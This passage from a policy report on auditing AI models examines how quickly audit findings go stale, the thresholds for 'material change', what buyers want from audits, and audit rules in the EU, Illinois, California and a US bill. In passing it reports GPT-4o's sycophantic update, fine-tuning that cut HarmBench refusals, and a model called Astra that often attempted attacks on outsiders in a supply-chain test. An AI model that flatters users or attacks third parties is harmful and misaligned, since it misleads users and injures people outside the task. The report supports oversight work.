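For an annual audit, the share of the year during which the latest finding still holds is the average of P(t) over 52 weeks:

(7/52) × (1 − exp(−52/7)) ≈ 13%.

An annual audit is valid for about seven weeks of the year, or 13%, and for most of those weeks the report hasn't been published yet. If only the weeks after publication count, coverage drops to about 6%. Quarterly audits would raise the 13% to about 45%, at roughly four times the cost.

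How long an audit stays valid depends on the assumed rate of change, which can be compared with three observed rates. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in its first year, or about one every ten weeks. The other two rates come from the monitoring studies.

| Source of the rate | Average time between changes | Still current six weeks after testing | Share of the year an annual audit covers |
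|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 7 weeks | 42% | 13% |
| GPT-4o's major updates, 2024–25 | about 10 weeks | 55% | 19% |
| 53 services monitored for 23 days | about 22 weeks | 76% | 38% |
| 189 services monitored in 2025 | about 60 weeks | 91% | 67% |

These rates measure different things. The monitoring studies count any change large enough to detect, even if it wouldn't matter to an auditor, and they can't detect new tools or filters. The GPT-4o rate covers only the updates OpenAI considered major. Seven weeks seems plausible for a popular consumer product but too short for a date-stamped version that a business buys through an API.

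Real model updates don't arrive at random. If a developer updates its model exactly every seven weeks and tells the auditor when, the auditor can test on the day after an update and publish a report that stays current for another week. An auditor who doesn't know the schedule and tests on a random day would publish a report that is still current only one time in seven. Advance notice would therefore help auditors a lot and take the developer very little effort.

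### Remedies that keep findings current

One remedy is to record what each finding depends on. Brundage and colleagues want every certification to specify the model version, the safety configuration, how people access the model, and the criteria for a material change. *R-BED* (2026) proposes a register with an entry for each piece of evidence, listing the exact model, prompts, tools, permissions, memory and monitoring it rests on, a review date, and the events that would invalidate it. A change then affects only the entries that depend on the altered part. Sometimes recording the change or having a person confirm that the evidence still holds is enough; otherwise, the auditor has to test again.

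This is good record-keeping and would have made the GPT-4o episode easier to follow, but it works only if the person who keeps the register hears about the change. An outside auditor or a buyer usually doesn't unless the developer tells them, so the developer decides when its own certificate comes into question. Facchini suggests that every response should carry a record of the exact version that produced it. Such a record would expose redirects but might miss other changes. The version name that providers already return matched the requested one in every 2026 run of the fairness audit, including those in which Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks.

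Another remedy is a new audit after every material change. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) reports a practitioner's caution against reassessing after every minor change, and recommends matching the size of the new review to the importance of the change. This is sensible, but the developer has to sort minor changes from major ones before anyone has tested them, and OpenAI misclassified its April 2025 update.

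An automatic expiry date works even if nobody notices that the model has changed. New York City treats a bias audit of a hiring tool as valid evidence for up to a year. But a good date is hard to choose. When changes arrive at random, an old finding is no more likely to fail tomorrow than a new one, so its age doesn't indicate when it should expire. If a product changes every seven weeks on average, a certificate would have to expire after 11 days to keep at least an 80% chance of still being right, and most auditors would need longer than that to write their report. A year would be far too long for that product, but might be too short for a model whose weights haven't changed.

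Continuous monitoring comes closest to solving the problem of audits going out of date when the model changes. Brundage and colleagues would check the parts that change faster more often. They propose a deep review of slow-changing things such as governance once or twice a year, a review after events such as a new release or a serious incident, and automatic monitoring of the live service. Certificates would be downgraded automatically when an assumption failed. The weak point is judging safety after an alarm, because quick tests can't settle the question and good tests take days or weeks. In the meantime, somebody has to decide whether customers can go on relying on the old finding.

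Another approach is to look for findings that stay valid longer. In the fairness audit, every provider's models favoured founders from elite universities in all sixteen runs over 13 months. Facchini therefore recommends auditing whole classes of models. The details of the bias still changed between versions. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others. Its successor funded them 33 points more often, but the gap between the amounts it gave to funded founders in the two groups shrank from about €30,000 to €9,000. Someone who looked only at the amounts would have concluded that the bias had nearly disappeared.

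Dangerous behaviour also may not be as stable as this preference. In UK AISI's supply-chain test, GPT-5.5 never attempted an attack, while Astra, also from OpenAI, often did. A class-wide finding based on GPT-5.5 would have been badly wrong about Astra.

### The test for "similarly safe" models

Letting an old audit cover a new model that closely resembles the audited one also saves effort. Signatories to the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to independent external evaluation, but according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can skip it by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to another that has already been shown to comply. The comparison covers benchmark performance and characteristics such as architecture. Companies rarely have this information about a competitor's model, so in practice they will mostly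 compare a new model with one of their own. *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that companies can be exempt from publishing summaries for models that are "similarly safe or safer".

There is a good case for a rule that keeps an audit valid after minor changes to the model. Without it, a developer that fixed a small bug might need a new outside evaluation, and few evaluators are available. A developer that expected to pay for an evaluation each time might also delay useful fixes.

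But architecture is a poor guide to safety after further training. Llama-3.2-3B had the same architecture before and after its clinical fine-tuning, and nearly the same medical score, but its refusals on HarmBench fell by almost 30 points. The comparison would miss this drop if the benchmarks measured only ability and didn't include a safety test such as HarmBench. The problem with the GPT-4o update would have been harder to catch, because OpenAI's tests generally looked good and none of them measured sycophancy. (Sycophancy may not be the kind of severe risk the Code is meant to address, but a test can miss a worse problem in the same way.) The rule seems safest when the new model is weaker than the old one or differs in a way an outsider can inspect. It is riskiest after training meant to change behaviour, which many updates involve.

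The developer also makes the comparison. An outside evaluator could at least choose the benchmarks, which would take a day or two and keep most of the saving.

### Why there is no agreed threshold

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no consensus on what should trigger a new certification. Accountants can set a materiality threshold in money, above which an error matters, but there is no common unit for measuring changes to an AI system.

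Computing power is the easiest sign of material change to measure. The EU's AI Act already uses it for another purpose, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concludes that fine-tuning before deployment probably counts towards that total. But a compute threshold can miss the changes that matter most. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out that it would miss small amounts of fine-tuning that remove safeguards, and that a company could stop training just below the threshold. A threshold based on the quantity of training data has the same two faults.

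Others would go by the type of change. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) discusses a proposal by Hacker and Holweg that counts system prompts, document retrieval and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, and heavier fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as substantial. The paper objects that this only shifts the dispute to which fine-tuning is minor. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples would sound minor to most people. One sentence in a prompt made a large difference to how often Astra attacked outsiders, so prompts don't belong in the insubstantial category either.

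Sorting model changes by type gives companies a reason to choose the type that carries fewer duties. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a company could steer a model with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, get much the same effect, and argue that it had made no substantial modification.

The remaining option is to define a material change by its measured effect, such as a drop in refusals of more than five points. This is right in principle because it measures what people care about, but nobody can apply the threshold without testing the new version, and its purpose was to determine whether that testing was needed. The choice of test would also depend on the claim being audited. The drift in GPT-4.1 would matter a great deal to someone who had certified how it treats French names, but not at all to someone who had tested it for help with biological weapons.

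A workable compromise might be for the auditor to choose a few cheap tests tied to the audit's specific claims, which the developer would have to run after every change, however small. A bad result would trigger a full review. The tests would still miss problems that nobody thought to test for, as happened at OpenAI in April 2025, but nobody would have to guess in advance which changes are small.

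### Who answers for a customer's version

If a hospital buys access to an audited model and fine-tunes it on its own patient records, the developer's audit doesn't cover the fine-tuned version. The developer may never see that version in use, and the hospital may assume that the original safety work still applies.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* explains that under the AI Act, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system counts as a provider and takes on a provider's obligations. If a hospital fine-tunes such a system and the change is substantial, the hospital becomes responsible for the system. Otherwise the responsibility presumably stays with the original provider, which didn't choose the training data and may not know how the data changed the model. Without a clear threshold for a substantial change, it is hard to tell who is responsible or when an auditor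 should return. It is also unclear how much a customer has to change a model to create a new general-purpose model, which would bring separate duties.

There are reasonable arguments for making either the customer or the developer responsible for testing a fine-tuned model. The customer made the change, knows the purpose and can test for it. The developer understands the model better, and if it offers fine-tuning as a service, it can check every version before it goes live. It is probably best to divide the work, with the developer testing that the general safeguards have survived and the customer testing the new use. This doesn't work for open-weight models, because the developer often doesn't know who has fine-tuned them. Only the customer can test those, and a small clinic that has just trained an assistant on its own records may not know that it needs to.

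## What developers and buyers want from an audit

A clinic that has trained its own assistant wants to know whether the assistant is safe for its patients. The developer of the underlying model mostly wants to find dangerous or embarrassing faults before anyone else does. Both might ask for an audit, but a report written for one may be of little use to the other.

### What their interests predict

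A developer should prefer testing before release, when it can fix faults quietly. After launch, it may have to fix them while customers complain and journalists run their own tests. It should also want the testing to be confidential, because results and methods can reveal trade secrets or help attackers, and it should want a scope and end date agreed in advance, because an open-ended audit could delay the launch. A developer has less to gain from an audit after release. It already holds the usage logs, and an outsider who reads them may find something the company then has to disclose. The main exception is after a scandal, when an outsider's word is more credible than the company's.

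A buyer has little at stake until it considers a purchase. It then wants to compare products before signing, check the chosen one in its own setting before staff rely on it, and hear about every material change afterwards. It cares about the configuration it will use, including its own instructions and databases. That configuration usually doesn't exist yet when the developer's auditor tests the product, so a buyer should care most about audits after release, for as long as it uses the product. It may want confidentiality as much as the developer does, because an audit of how it uses AI could expose its mistakes.

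An insurer typically sells cover for a year at a time, so it should want evidence before setting the price and again at renewal, as well as notice of material changes in between. An investor wants to learn about problems before it invests, but once it owns shares, its interests look much like the developer's.

### What developers say and what they arrange

The Frontier Model Forum's account of outside assessment draws on practices its members use or have considered, but doesn't count how many companies use each one. The Forum wants assessors to get only the information they need, and to show that they can protect secrets before they receive any. This fits the prediction about confidentiality and scope.

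The fit is looser on timing. The Forum thinks a review of the developer's test methods is most useful early, while the developer can still change them. It prefers outsiders to run their own open-ended tests on a model nearly ready for release or already in use. It also concedes that the most dangerous attacks may be discovered only after release, when many different adversaries probe the system. Most of all, the members seem to want to choose the time themselves.

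OpenAI and Anthropic have also given their views to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that invited comments in April 2023 on how to hold AI developers accountable. OpenAI said in its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) that it generally did its red-teaming while a model was still in development. It chose the outside testers, gave them early access and validated their results itself. It didn't propose that outsiders come back after release, though it said assessments should allow for systems changing over time. Anthropic's *Charting a path to AI accountability* went further, recommending mandatory external red-teaming before release. Anthropic wanted auditors who were technically literate, careful with secrets and able to do "robust but lightweight assessments".

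NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) summarises respondents' views on compulsory evaluations. GovAI, a research centre that sells no models, wanted developers of foundation models to undergo outside audits both before and after deployment. Several industry groups opposed any such requirement, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) reported "strong apprehensions" about it. NTIA cites OpenAI as thinking that voluntary commitments should suffice for matters such as testing before deployment, but OpenAI made the milder claim that they had a role before new laws took full effect. OpenAI also supported licensing for the most capable future models, possibly with a risk assessment before deployment as a condition.

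Companies that write to a government agency have reason to sound responsible, and these submissions are more than three years old. Anthropic's position has since changed, and in June it proposed a framework that would require developers to publish their test findings and answer to a government agency (Anthropic, 2026). Quartz (2026) reports that at least one qualified independent evaluator would review the findings. Developers would still run the main tests. Compulsory publication doesn't fit the prediction that developers want to fix faults quietly, though Anthropic may mind publishing less if its competitors have to publish too.

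Figures for what developers spend on outside testing are hard to find, so the testing they arrange has to serve as evidence of what they value. According to OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 external red-teamers from 29 countries worked on GPT-4o before its launch, with access to successive versions of the model over several months. Two years later, the assessor SecureBio got four days with Astra. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI may have been releasing models faster by then. But red-teamers help to improve the product, whereas an assessor may publish a judgement on it, so a developer that wants its faults fixed quietly would give red-teamers more time and access.

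The embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI don't fit the prediction, because they bring outsiders in during training. Both companies agreed to them after the incidents of summer 2026 became public, so the assessments may show what developers accept under pressure rather than what they would choose.

### What buyers say they want

No researchers seem to have asked developers and buyers the same question about audit timing. The evidence on buyers comes from interviews and surveys that were mostly about other topics.

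The most detailed interviews concern British defence, intelligence and policing. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 interviews held between August and October 2025. ("Assurance" is the usual British term for checking whether a system deserves trust, and it covers more than audits.) Some interviewees sold assurance, so the sample of buyers was even smaller. The buyers wanted assurance because mistakes could kill people or cause miscarriages of justice, and because they needed to distinguish what a system could do from marketing claims. Several interviewees thought suppliers had a conflict of interest when they vouched for their own products.

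Karner and colleagues also say that software updates and changes in the data can make continuous monitoring and testing necessary. One would expect this view from buyers, given their interests, but Karner and colleagues cite only one interview for it.

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a much larger study by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), combines an online survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries with 30 interviews, as well as focus groups involving 35 members of the public. Almost all the business leaders surveyed knew of risk assessments (98%) and compliance audits (94%), but only 62% knew of bias audits and 35% of red-teaming. Only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with the law. The published results don't cover when respondents would want an audit, and they don't separate firms that develop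 AI from firms that only use it. However, respondents who had never heard of red-teaming are unlikely to have a view on when it should happen.

Some buyers have opposed compulsory audits. The objectors in NTIA's summary include HRPA, which represents the personnel chiefs of large employers, and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents American health insurers. HRPA argued that there were no accepted standards for measuring bias, and that audits might be burdensome and infringe intellectual property. Audits of AI in hiring would probably have covered employers' own use of it, so these buyers were objecting as companies that might be audited themselves.

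### What buyers pay for

Monitoring after release doesn't seem to sell well, even though the interests described above give buyers reason to want it. Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* describes a workshop held in Glasgow by Britain's National Physical Laboratory and Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. Assurance providers said that they did most of their work before deployment and that monitoring afterwards was the service clients requested least.

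This is the most direct evidence on timing, and it goes against the prediction, but it has two weaknesses. Pratt doesn't say how many providers he heard from or whether their clients were developers or buyers, and the word "deployment" is again ambiguous. A hospital that tests an assistant before switching it on would call the test pre-deployment, even if the developer released the model a year earlier. So some of the work that providers count as "before deployment" may be exactly what a buyer should want.

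At the workshop, 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in the field, and 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation as the most promising remedy. But the attendees were largely people who provide, study or make policy on assurance, so these figures are weak evidence of what buyers think.

Sellers of security services report a similar pattern. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) draws on a survey of 50 AI security providers and 200 software security providers, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Penetration testing, in which hired attackers try to break into a system, was the dominant service. Providers offered the most services for a system's design and development and somewhat fewer for later stages. AI security firms' services for the end of a system's life were more limited or experimental.

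Buyers with skilled staff may do more assurance than other buyers while purchasing less of it, so low sales don't necessarily mean that buyers go without checks. Karner and colleagues describe an organisation in the British intelligence community that does nearly all its assurance in-house and uses outside tools only for specialist tasks. Police forces, by contrast, outsourced tests of the accuracy and bias of live facial recognition to the National Physical Laboratory, which subcontracted a private company.

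The reasons companies buy audits may also explain when they buy them. According to Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, regulation, liability or market expectations drive demand. The providers interviewed for *Ensuring Trustworthy AI*, a study by the DRCF, a group of British regulators, likewise thought regulators could do much to increase demand. A company that buys an audit because a rule or a customer requires a certificate will buy it when the certificate is due, and has no particular reason to pay for monitoring after that.

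### Insurers and investors

Insurers have only recently taken an interest. techUK (2026) reports that Armilla, founded in 2021 to evaluate AI systems, began selling AI liability insurance in April 2025, and that by late that year major insurers were exploring ways to exclude AI from their ordinary liability policies. Wahl (2026), writing for Armilla in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, hopes insurers will charge less to customers who have had an independent assessment. He accepts that methods for measuring AI risk aren't yet good enough to price it accurately, and that most policies don't mention AI.

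Even a well-informed insurer would want to know about a narrower range of harms than a hospital would. Partnership on AI expects insurance to deal mainly with legal liability, so an insurer has little reason to look for harms that nobody will sue over.

There is almost no evidence about what investors want from an audit. Wahl notes that Partnership on AI addresses some of its recommendations to investors, but there seems to be no published survey of which audits they want or when they want them.

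### A hospital buys an audited model

Suppose a hospital wants software to draft discharge letters, which tell patients and their family doctors about the treatment given and the medicines to take. A supplier has fine-tuned a general model on clinical text and connected it to the hospital's record system. Outside auditors examined the original model at roughly AAL-1 before its release, and the supplier attaches their report to its bid.

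| Matter | What the audit tells the hospital | What the hospital must still find out |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | Which version of the original model the auditors tested, and when | Whether the supplier started from that version, and what its fine-tuning changed |
| **Dangerous requests** | Whether some weeks of testing brought out serious help with, say, weapons or cyberattacks | Whether the fine-tuned version still refuses such requests |
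| **Filters** | How well the developer's filters worked, if the auditors tested them | Whether the supplier's product runs behind the same filters |
| **Accuracy** | Probably nothing | How often a draft gives a wrong dose or omits an allergy, and for which patients |
| **Patient data** | Probably nothing | Where the records go, who can read them, and whether one patient's details can turn up in another's letter |
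| **Staff** | Nothing | Whether busy doctors correct the drafts or sign them unread |
| **Updates** | How the model behaved on the test dates | Who will announce a change, and whether the hospital can delay it |

The audit gives the hospital some evidence about the developer and spares it from testing for dangers it can't assess. But most of what could hurt a patient is in the right-hand column. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* says that assurance matters most at the level of the whole system. The hospital's case shows why, since its system didn't exist when the auditors did their work.

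The hospital can measure accuracy only with its own records. Suppose its doctors check 300 drafts and find no serious error. The true error rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence, the upper limit after *n* drafts with no errors is about 3/*n*). If the software drafts 1,000 letters a week, up to ten could contain a serious error. To lower that limit to one a week, the doctors would have to check 3,000 drafts before the software goes live and again find no serious error.

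They would also have to keep checking afterwards. Suppose an update raises the rate of serious errors to 1%, and a doctor checks 50 randomly chosen drafts each week. At ten minutes a draft, this takes more than eight hours a week. The chance of catching at least one bad draft in the first week is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Over four weeks it rises to 87%, but by then the software has produced around 40 bad drafts. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much work monitoring would be for a buyer, and perhaps why so few request it.

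### Why buyers who want assurance may not buy it

Audits are expensive, but the burden depends on who pays. In NTIA's summary, the Chamber of Commerce puts the cost at "hundreds of thousands of dollars", while another respondent, the Certification Working Group, calls the costs modest compared with the cost of developing a system. Both can be right, because a sum that a frontier developer would hardly notice could be more than a hospital pays for the software itself. Public bodies also buy slowly. Karner and colleagues found that much of the funding for autonomous systems in British defence would not arrive until 2027, which leaves little to spend on assuring them.

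A hospital that pays for tests of a widely used product also helps every other hospital that uses it, so each has a reason to wait for another to go first. Economists call this benefit to others a positive externality, and Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* identifies it as one of four market barriers. The problem is smaller for tests on a hospital's own records, because the results apply less well to other hospitals.

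Buyers also struggle to judge what is on sale. Karner and colleagues heard "assurance" used for anything from narrow technical tests to help with compliance paperwork, and many organisations had no way to decide which they needed. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says that the quality of the products is unclear, and that no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, issues any of the existing certifications. It also cites a World Privacy Forum finding that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. A hospital that can't tell a careful assessor from a careless one might reasonably decide not to pay for an assessment.

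This confusion isn't new. Burges Salmon's *Barriers and enablers to effective AI assurance* summarises an earlier British government study, which found that a lack of knowledge and skills was a high-priority barrier to AI assurance in all three sectors it examined: recruitment, finance and self-driving vehicles.

A buyer's assessor may then be unable to access the model. The hospital's contract is with the supplier, which may have only ordinary customer access to the original model. The British government reports that companies withhold information to protect commercial secrets or because they put delivery first, and that some fear sharing too much would make their systems less secure. Limited access probably helps explain why AI developers were the largest group (225) among the 524 firms that DSIT counted as selling AI assurance in Britain. Partnership on AI thinks that pressure from buyers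 could open up access, but that governments may have to step in. A defence ministry might be able to make access a condition of a contract, but a single hospital probably lacks the bargaining power.

Finally, many buyers think they already have the assurance they need. About half of the security providers in DSIT's 2026 survey said that clients showed little interest when they believed their existing security was enough or underestimated the risk of a breach. Karner and colleagues found that some people in defence and security assume that every system their organisation buys has already been through assurance. The hospital's supplier may well hold ISO 27001, a common certificate for how an organisation manages information security, and a recent penetration test. Both help protect patient records, but the software could still leave a penicillin allergy out of a discharge letter. A procurement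 officer who sees the certificate, the penetration test and the developer's audit in the same bid could easily assume that someone has checked the letters for such errors.

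## What laws and voluntary agreements require

The rules on frontier AI concern catastrophes and apply to the few companies able to train the most powerful models, so they wouldn't make anyone check the hospital's letters for such errors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Congress has not passed, counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

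Little auditing of frontier AI was compulsory in early December 2026. Illinois is the only American state that has ordered independent audits of frontier developers, and these start in 2028. In the EU, companies that signed the Code of Practice must arrange independent evaluations before they release certain models. New York is not in the table below because its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires safety disclosures but no independent audit. California's earlier law on frontier AI, SB 53, also requires safety disclosures but no independent audit, according to Cooley (2026).

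| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House Accord | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Act binding; companies choose whether to sign the Code | Law; audits from 1 January 2028 | Law; audits voluntary | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | Bill, not passed |
| **Who must be audited** | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵ training operations) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Nobody | The companies that signed, by their own promise | Large developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for the largest |
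| **Before or after release** | Before, with outside access afterwards | Not tied to release | Either | Unclear | Not tied to release |
| **How often** | For each new model, with exceptions | Yearly | No fixed interval | Unclear | Yearly; for the largest, also at least every six months |
| **What triggers a new audit** | A new model, or a change that undermines the old risk assessment | The date | The developer's own decision | Unclear | The date; for the largest, also a material change or a government order |
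| **Who chooses the auditor** | The developer; the Commission for its own evaluations | The developer | The developer | Unclear | The developer; the largest must also pick a licensed verifier |
| **Who pays** | Not fixed, in practice usually the developer | The developer | Presumably the developer | Unclear | The developer |
| **What is published** | A summary of the developer's own report, where needed to manage the risk | A summary and a redacted audit report | Unclear | Unclear | A summary and a redacted audit report |

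### Evaluation before release in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, including by red-teaming, but the evaluator doesn't have to be an outsider. The duty to use outside evaluators comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies that sign the Code can use it to demonstrate that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, have to demonstrate compliance to the European Commission in another way.

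Before a signatory puts a model on the European market, qualified independent evaluators must test it, in addition to the signatory's own tests. A signatory can skip the independent tests if the model passes the "similarly safe" test, or if the signatory looked for a qualified evaluator early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint one. A signatory that failed to appoint an evaluator must allow for the missing evidence when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

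The second exception is reasonable when there are so few evaluators, but it's easy to abuse because the developer runs the search, judges who is qualified and sets the terms. A company that offered evaluators four days with the model, as OpenAI gave SecureBio, might find no qualified evaluator willing to take the job.

The Code also requires signatories to monitor a model after its release. They must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, including its chain of thought, and to a version with few safeguards. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and follow certain rules. This promise is close to the safe harbour that researchers asked for in 2024, but it covers only chosen evaluators.

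Under the Code, a developer must update its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, if further training, new tools or more computing materially undermines the argument that a model's risks are acceptable. When the developer makes the change itself, it must update the report before customers get the new version. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a stronger model is less than a month away. These deadlines apply to the developer's reports, not to outside audits.

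Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, under Article 92 of the EU AI Act. It can do so to judge compliance when a developer's documents aren't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including source code. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 is the only rule now in force under which the developer doesn't choose who examines it.

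### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The bill had passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a safety framework and an audit take effect a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

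According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. It requires audits only for frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that crosses this revenue threshold later has 90 days to hire an auditor, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

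The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the auditor must have demonstrated expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial interest in the developer. According to Morrison Foerster, the developer also can't make the payment depend on the audit's results.

The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied and on its internal controls, the procedures and people meant to make the company follow its own rules. Each developer writes its own framework for managing catastrophic risk, so much of the audit will check whether the company did what it promised. That is useful, but a company with a vague framework would pass more easily than one with a strict framework.

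Illinois also requires a developer to publish a transparency report before it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must summarise its risk assessments and any involvement of outside evaluators. A developer that used no outside evaluators could presumably say so and release the model anyway.

### California's voluntary scheme and the White House Accord

California has chosen to regulate AI auditors but leave audits optional. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets up a voluntary framework in which a state agency recognises independent organisations that can assess AI systems, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to certify these organisations, according to an article reproduced in *California is deciding who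 may verify AI*, from McNerney's office. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity (CIO Dive).

It is less clear what a certified organisation would check. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed an earlier version of SB 813, in which a "covered audit" could be either a check that a system complied with state law or an assessment against an advanced safety standard. Because these are very different jobs, a buyer who sees that a certified organisation audited a product would still have to ask which one it did.

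Even so, the scheme could help a buyer like the hospital choose an assessor, because a state list would at least exclude those that fail basic requirements. But the scheme doesn't require the developer to give the assessor access.

The White House Accord is a promise by companies to the president and has no legal force. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump planned to name someone to oversee it. The term "external auditor" would probably cover either a team like METR's at Anthropic or an accounting firm that confirms the company has a procedure for approving releases.

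### One developer, three releases

Suppose a developer sells in both the EU and Illinois and has signed the Code. In 2029 it releases three models, A, B and C. Its Illinois auditor reports each March on the previous calendar year. (The law requires an annual audit; the month is invented.)

| Date | What the developer does | Under the EU Code | In Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **February 2029** | Releases model A | Outside evaluators test A before release | The developer publishes a transparency report |
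| **March** | Nothing new | Monitoring of A continues | The audit report on 2028 comes out |
| **April** | Lets A act in customers' email and browsers | An updated risk assessment before launch, if the change is material | A new transparency report, if the change is substantial |
| **June** | Releases a stronger model, B | Outside evaluators test B before release | A transparency report |
| **September** | Staff start using model C internally | The developer runs lighter tests of its own | The developer's framework applies to internal use |
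| **November** | Releases C | Outside evaluators test C before release | A transparency report |
| **March 2030** | Nothing new | Monitoring continues | The audit report on 2029 comes out |

In 2029, Europe gets three outside evaluations, assuming no exception applies, and Illinois gets one audit. The public waits 13 months after A's release for an audit report that covers it, and by then the company may have withdrawn A. The wait is nine months for B and four months for C.

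Suppose C can do something dangerous that the developer's own tests missed. The EU's evaluators could find this in October, before the company releases the model. The Illinois auditor starts months after the release and mainly examines the company's conduct, so it might not test C at all.

The result is different if the fault lies in the company. Suppose the developer's framework requires two senior people to approve any internal use of a new model, and in September nobody asks them. Evaluators who test C in October would have no particular reason to learn about this. An auditor who compares the framework with the company's approval records should notice the missing approval, though the report comes six months late. An annual audit, unlike a rule tied to release, could also cover a model the company never releases, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, if the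 company's framework covers that model.

Developers can exploit both per-release and annual audit requirements. If every release requires an evaluation, a developer can save money by bundling changes into fewer releases or by calling a new model a minor update. An annual audit costs the same however many models the developer releases, so there is less reason to do either. But the developer knows when the auditor is coming, and the audit provides no evidence about models released after it.

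The EU rules seem better suited to detecting dangerous models, and the Illinois rules to detecting careless companies. A developer that sells in both places will be subject to both sets of rules, so customers in one place may benefit from the rules in the other.

### The FRONTIER Act in December 2026

The federal bill, H.R. 9925, would combine the two approaches. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. Developers of frontier models would need an annual audit much like that of Illinois if, over the previous three years, they had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need continuing assessment by a government-licensed private verifier.

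This verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. It would have to describe any material limit on its access. If it concluded that new information, new abilities or a material change to a model had invalidated an earlier finding, it would have seven days to submit a supplementary report. The developer would then have seven days to explain what it would do about the problem, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether it thought that was enough. A Commerce Department official could order an extra assessment after a serious incident or a substantial modification.

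The bill deals more directly than any of the other texts with findings that go out of date, but it leaves open the hardest question, which is when a change to a model requires an assessment of catastrophic risk. It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that "necessitates" such an assessment. This is circular, since the definition is meant to establish when an assessment is necessary. The bill's examples are a new feature, a new fine-tuning option and the release of the weights. They don't include further training by the developer, which was the main change in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write proper criteria.

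A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would also have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. At present, an outside assessor with an alarming result has to rely on the developer to act on it.

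None of this is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and in September it was still pending there. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor.

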